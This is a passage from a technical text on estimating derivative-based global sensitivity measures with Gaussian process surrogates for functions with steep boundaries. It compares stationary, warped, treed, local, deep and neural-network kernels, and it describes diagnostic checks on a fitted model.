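Before any data are observed, the slope has the same variance at every location $x$. This variance is $\sigma_f^2/\ell^2$ for the squared exponential kernel and 5/3 times as large for Matérn-5/2. With several inputs, each has its own length-scale, but the variance of the slope along it is still constant over its whole range.

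A function can instead have a slope of 0 on 95% of the range and 20 on the other 5%. Its mean squared slope is 20, so a normal distribution with the same mean square has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Under that distribution, a slope that large would occur at fewer than one in 100,000 points, but this function has it at one in 20. Networks with stable regions resemble this function more than a typical draw from a stationary GP.

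### A function that is flat on 95% of its range

Let $f$ be 0 up to $x = 0.475$, rise linearly to 1 at $x = 0.525$, and stay at 1 up to $x = 1$. With $x$ uniform on [0, 1], the DGSM of $f$ is 20. Ten noiseless runs at $x = 0.05, 0.15, \ldots, 0.95$ return 0 for the first five and 1 for the last five.

If we now fit a GP with a squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.25, a length-scale of 0.025 suits the boundary because it gives the slope a prior standard deviation of 20. A length-scale of 0.1 is a compromise between the boundary and the flat parts.

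| Length-scale | Prior slope variance | Plug-in DGSM | Full-posterior DGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 400 | 72 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 13 | 15 |
| Exact value | – | 20 | 20 |

With the short length-scale, neighbouring runs are four length-scales apart and do little to constrain the GP's slopes between them. The slope variance there returns almost to 400, although the function is flat. Even the plug-in estimate is too high, because the posterior mean moves back towards 0.5 between runs, which gives it slopes that the function doesn't have. Extra runs inside the boundary would correct the slopes in the central gap, but the other 90% of the range would still contribute 342 to the full-posterior DGSM.

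With the longer length-scale, the fitted curve blurs the boundary. Its slope at the centre is 11.7 instead of 20, and it ripples on both sides. The ten outputs are about 15 times as probable under this length-scale as under the shorter one, so fitting the length-scale to these runs would favour the longer one.

Either error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second input adds $4x_2$ to the output and the GP recovers this part exactly. The second input's DGSM is 16, below the first input's 20, but the longer length-scale gives the first input 13 or 15 and ranks it second. If the second input adds $5x_2$ instead, its DGSM is 25 and it should rank first, but the shorter length-scale puts the first input far ahead.

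The GP's error bars do not show how inaccurate the slope estimate is. With the longer length-scale, the slope at the centre of the boundary has a posterior standard deviation of 0.15, so the true slope is more than 50 standard deviations from the estimate. For a fixed kernel, the posterior variance does not depend on the outputs, so it is the same whether the outputs jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring runs or all ten are equal. Sample paths do not show the error either, because they all cross the boundary at nearly the same slope.

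Booth (2025), in *Gradient-enhancement and Gradient Predictions for Deep Gaussian Process Modeling*, found the same problem with five runs of a smooth step function. A stationary GP predicted the slope badly and was overconfident. Adding the exact slope at each run greatly improved the fit, but the uncertainty was then too large on the flat parts. Both errors can occur in one fit. Booth, Cooper and Gramacy (2023), in *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates*, fitted a stationary GP to a function that is wavy on the left and nearly straight on the right. The fit was too smooth on the left, and its uncertainty was too large on the right.

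### Warping the inputs

The ten outputs show only that the function rises by 1 somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Any function that does so has a DGSM of at least 10, with no upper limit, so finding the true value takes runs inside that gap, whatever the kernel. With those runs, a non-stationary model can fit the rapid variation there without assuming it in the flat parts.

One way is to stretch the input. A warp $w(x)$ maps each input to a new position, and a stationary GP $g$ models the output as a function of that position. Since $f(x) = g(w(x))$, the chain rule gives a prior slope variance of

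$$\mathrm{Var}\left(f'(x)\right) = w'(x)^2\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\ell^2}.$$

Let $w$ have slope 20 inside the boundary and slope 1 elsewhere. With a length-scale of 0.5 in the new coordinate, the prior slope variance is 400 inside the boundary and 1 on the flat parts. Before any data, the expected DGSM is 21, close to the true 20.

If the warp is known, the slope formulas stay in closed form and only gain the factor $w'(x)$, and the fit takes hardly longer than an ordinary one. However, the formula that averages the gradient matrix over all inputs without sampling no longer applies in general, so one has to average over sampled points. If the warp is unknown, estimating it takes model runs. Warping each input separately also can't single out a diagonal boundary, such as $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, because that boundary crosses every value of both inputs.

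A linear warp does not help with uneven variation, because under a map $x \mapsto Lx$ the difference between two points becomes $L(x - x')$, so a stationary kernel still depends only on $x - x'$. Wycoff and colleagues use such a warp to rotate and rescale the inputs so that the output is equally sensitive to every direction on average, then fit local models. The matrix in a recursive feature machine's kernel has the same limitation. Both linear maps change which directions matter, but neither accounts for the function being steeper in some parts of the input range than in others.

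### Splitting the range and fitting locally

A treed GP divides the input range by repeatedly splitting it in two on a single input, then fits a separate stationary GP to each part. Each part has its own length-scales, so a steep part no longer affects the fit in a flat one. In Booth and colleagues' example of a rocket booster gliding back through the atmosphere, the tree first splits at 1.45 times the speed of sound, then splits the slower part by the angle of attack. The software samples many trees and averages over them because the data rarely determine exactly where to split.

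The slope formulas are unchanged within each part, but the separate fits need not meet at the borders. With the ten runs above, a tree would probably split near $x = 0.5$. Both parts then have constant outputs, so both fitted slopes are zero and the estimated DGSM is zero. The whole change in the output is now a jump at the border, which the slopes leave out. *Sequential Design for Simulators with Sharp Variations via Deep Gaussian Process Gradients* (Yang, Ming and Guillas, 2025) also notes that when a function changes steeply but continuously, runs on the two sides of a split cannot be used together to predict the output near it.

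Total Sobol indices are computed from outputs alone, so jumps at the borders affect them less. Guenther, Lee and Gray, in *Sequential Design for Achieving Estimated Accuracy of Global Sensitivities*, used treed GPs to estimate these indices for a function that varies in one quadrant and is flat elsewhere. Their method adds runs where the surrogate is uncertain, and it placed most of the new runs in the varying quadrant.

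Treed GPs split the input space along one input at a time, which suits engineering inputs such as speed or angle better than directions in activation space. Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer (2023), in *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems*, allow slanted splits and learn their positions by gradient-based fitting. They designed the method for small numbers of runs.

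Local GP methods fit a new GP for every prediction, using only nearby runs. Where the function is flat, the neighbouring runs all have the same output, so the fitted slope is close to zero. Each fit uses few runs, so the method can handle huge datasets. In an example from Booth and colleagues, each prediction uses 50 of more than 40,000 runs, and predicting over a dense grid takes less than a minute on eight processor cores.

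The slope formula applies as long as the set of neighbours stays the same, but the fitted surface can jump where the set changes. A more serious problem for DGSMs is that separate predictions have no joint distribution. Without one, we can't draw sample paths, so we can't put an error bar on the average squared slope or estimate the probability that one input ranks above another.

Booth and colleagues compared these methods on a simulation of atmospheric drag on the Hubble telescope, with eight inputs and 10,000 runs. The treed GP predicted drag best, followed by a deep GP. They think the treed GP won because the angle of the solar panels causes regime changes, which splitting on one input captures well. The local GP did worse than an ordinary stationary GP. They measured errors in the predicted drag but not in its derivatives.

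### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep GP models the warp as another GP and learns it from the data. In the usual two-layer version, the inner layer maps the $d$ inputs to $d$ new coordinates $w_1, \dots, w_d$, each modeled by its own GP, and the outer layer is a GP from these coordinates to the output. On Booth's smooth step, the inner layer squeezed the flat parts together and stretched the middle. Because the new coordinates mix the inputs, a deep GP can also follow a diagonal boundary.

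The slope follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each factor in the slope is normal when the warped positions are fixed, but a product of normal variables is not, so the slope has no exact closed-form posterior. Booth therefore samples the warp. Given one sampled warp, the inner slopes are known and the outer slopes have the usual normal posterior. Averaging the slope's squared mean plus its variance over many sampled warps gives the expected squared slope.

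Yang and colleagues use a faster approximation. They draw several possible inner layers and derive the mean slope for each in closed form. For the covariance, they evaluate the outer slope at the mean warped position. This ignores part of the uncertainty about the warp, but their bound on the resulting error shrinks with more runs.

Sampling a deep GP takes far longer than fitting one ordinary GP, because every step repeats the matrix computations of an ordinary fit. Booth ran 10,000 steps for each deep GP in the main tests and kept 1,000, and predicting the slopes was often the slowest part. If the exact gradient of each run also goes into the fit, the eight-strength design from earlier has 120 outputs and 960 slopes, enough to need an approximation that conditions each value on only a few neighbours. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* (2026)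 estimates the most probable warp from small batches of runs instead of sampling, but a single warp leaves out the uncertainty about where the boundary lies.

Booth tested slope predictions on three functions with flat parts and steep transitions, using 30 random designs for each. The deep GP was slightly better than the stationary GP on the function with two inputs and 25 runs. Its advantage was much larger on the function with three inputs and 30 runs, which had plateaus separated by a steep drop. On that function, and on the one with six inputs and 100 runs, the deep GP predicted slopes better from outputs alone than a stationary GP that also received the exact gradients. A gradient adds one value per input to each run, so on these two functions the right kernel helped more than several times as much data. Deep GPs also predicted the forces in four small molecules better, with only 7 to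 16 training runs.

Yang and colleagues tested a function that oscillates faster towards one corner of its domain. In the table, the error is the length of the difference between the estimated and true gradients divided by the length of the true gradient, averaged over test points. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the error bars, and lower is better.

| Inputs | Runs | Error, GP | Error, deep GP | Score, GP | Score, deep GP |
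|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The deep GP's slopes were more accurate in every case, but its error bars were not reliably better. Yang and colleagues suggest that the error bars are sometimes too wide. With four inputs, the slope error was still 41% after 300 runs. A slope that is 41% too small gives a squared slope that is 65% too small.

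Neither paper reports DGSMs, and their error measures may not indicate how accurate a DGSM would be. The relative error weights all test points equally, while a DGSM depends mostly on the steepest points. In the boundary example, a model could be perfect on the flat 95% of the range and still get the DGSM entirely wrong.

Deep GPs can also help to place runs along the boundary of a steep region. Yang and colleagues define this region as the points where the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold. They look for points that the deep GP gives about even odds of being inside the region, and they balance this criterion against the uncertainty of the output to avoid clustering runs in one spot. For functions with sharp transitions, this gave more accurate output predictions than existing designs. Runs along the boundary are useful for DGSMs but not enough, because estimating the average also requires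 accurate slopes inside the region.

### Kernels from neural networks

Another option is to pass the inputs through a neural network and apply an ordinary kernel to the features it computes:

$$k(x, x') = k_0\left(\phi(x), \phi(x')\right).$$

The features $\phi$ are a learned warp of the inputs, and backpropagation gives the warp's derivatives, so the slope formulas stay in closed form. But a feature network has many parameters, and a few dozen runs can't determine them. The network may also map two different inputs to the same features, in which case the GP predicts identical outputs for them, with no uncertainty about the difference.

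The features could come from the network under study, such as its activations at a late layer. The boundary may already be stretched out there, which would make the remaining function easier to fit. But this requires backpropagating from that layer to the inputs, and anyone who can do that can usually compute the exact slopes too.

Infinitely wide networks provide a kernel without any training. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units and random weights:

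$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi\left(w_j^{\top}x + b_j\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and all the weights are independent with mean zero. The output is a sum of $H$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of points become jointly normal as $H$ grows, so the network becomes a GP. Its kernel is the average of $\phi(w^{\top}x + b)\,\phi(w^{\top}x' + b)$ over the random weights, times the variance of $v$. Li and colleagues credit this result to Neal (1996) and cite later work that extends it to deep networks and modern architectures.

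These kernels are generally not stationary, since they depend on where the two points lie relative to the origin. Even so, they may not solve the problem. With ReLU activations, the slope along input $i$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)\,\mathbb{E}\left[w_i^2\,\mathbb{1}(w^{\top}x + b > 0)\right].$$

If the weights have symmetric distributions, flipping all the signs of a unit's $w$ and $b$ gives an equally likely unit. At almost any point, exactly one of the two is switched on, so the expectation is half of $\mathbb{E}[w_i^2]$ for any $x$. The slope variance is therefore the same everywhere, as it is for a stationary kernel, even though this kernel is non-stationary. With activations that level off, such as the sigmoid, the slope variance is highest near the origin and falls with distance, because units are more likely to be saturated at points far from the origin. This variation helps only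 if the function's steep region is near the origin.

A trained network of finite width departs from this limit because it learns features. Its hidden units change during training to suit the task, and it can form steep boundaries where the data require them. Janiak and colleagues saw boundaries sharpen in this way. The infinite-width kernel describes their networks before this sharpening, because it depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Conditioning the GP on data changes its predictions but not its kernel.

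### Checks on a fitted GP

The problem can be missed if accuracy is measured only over the whole range. In the ten-run example with the longer length-scale, the GP explains about 98% of the variance of the output at random new points, yet its plug-in DGSM is a third too low. Errors by region reveal the problem, since the prediction is off by 0.22 at the edge of the boundary and by 0.13 in the middle of the next gap, but by only about 0.01 near the ends of the range.

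Guenther and colleagues expect standardised errors (errors divided by the GP's standard deviation) to lie between −3 and 3 and to centre on zero. At the edge of the boundary, the standardised error is more than 8.

The test points have to include the boundary, though. If a region covers 5% of the range, twenty random points will all miss it 36% of the time. The user can find the boundary by taking two runs with very different outputs, evaluating the point halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the interval with the larger change. Four extra runs narrow a gap of 0.1 to less than 0.01. The user should then place some of the test points inside the boundary and report the errors at those points separately.

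The GP's slope predictions need a separate check against exact gradients or, if these are unavailable, against differences between pairs of runs closer together than the boundary is wide. The check divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, squares the result, and averages within each region. If the error bars are right, the average is about 1 everywhere. In the example, the long length-scale gives nearly 3,000 at the centre of the boundary, where its error bars are too narrow, and the short one gives about a quarter on the flat parts, where its error bars are too wide. Averaging the two regions together could hide both faults. For networks, this check is most useful when done on a small open model before the same GP method is applied to a closed one.

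One check that needs no new runs is to split the existing runs at the middle of one input, fit a separate GP to each half, and compare the length-scales and DGSMs. For a uniform input, the DGSM over the whole range is the average of the DGSMs over the two halves, so the whole-range estimate should agree with the average of the two half-range estimates. In the example, all the outputs in each half are identical, so both plug-in DGSMs are zero, compared with 13 for the whole range. A disagreement this large means that the whole-range estimate depends on how the function behaves between the two sets of runs. If the boundary lay well inside one half, that half would have a much shorter length-scale than the other. Several splits along each input are worth trying, because a single split may leave both halves equally uneven.

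Guenther and colleagues also add a dummy variable that has no effect on the output and check that its estimated sensitivity shrinks to zero. With a full-posterior DGSM, the dummy's score shows how much prior uncertainty alone can contribute. But a GP tends to give a dummy a long length-scale, which keeps its prior slope variance small. An input with a steep boundary gets a short length-scale, so its DGSM can be badly inflated even when the dummy's is close to zero.
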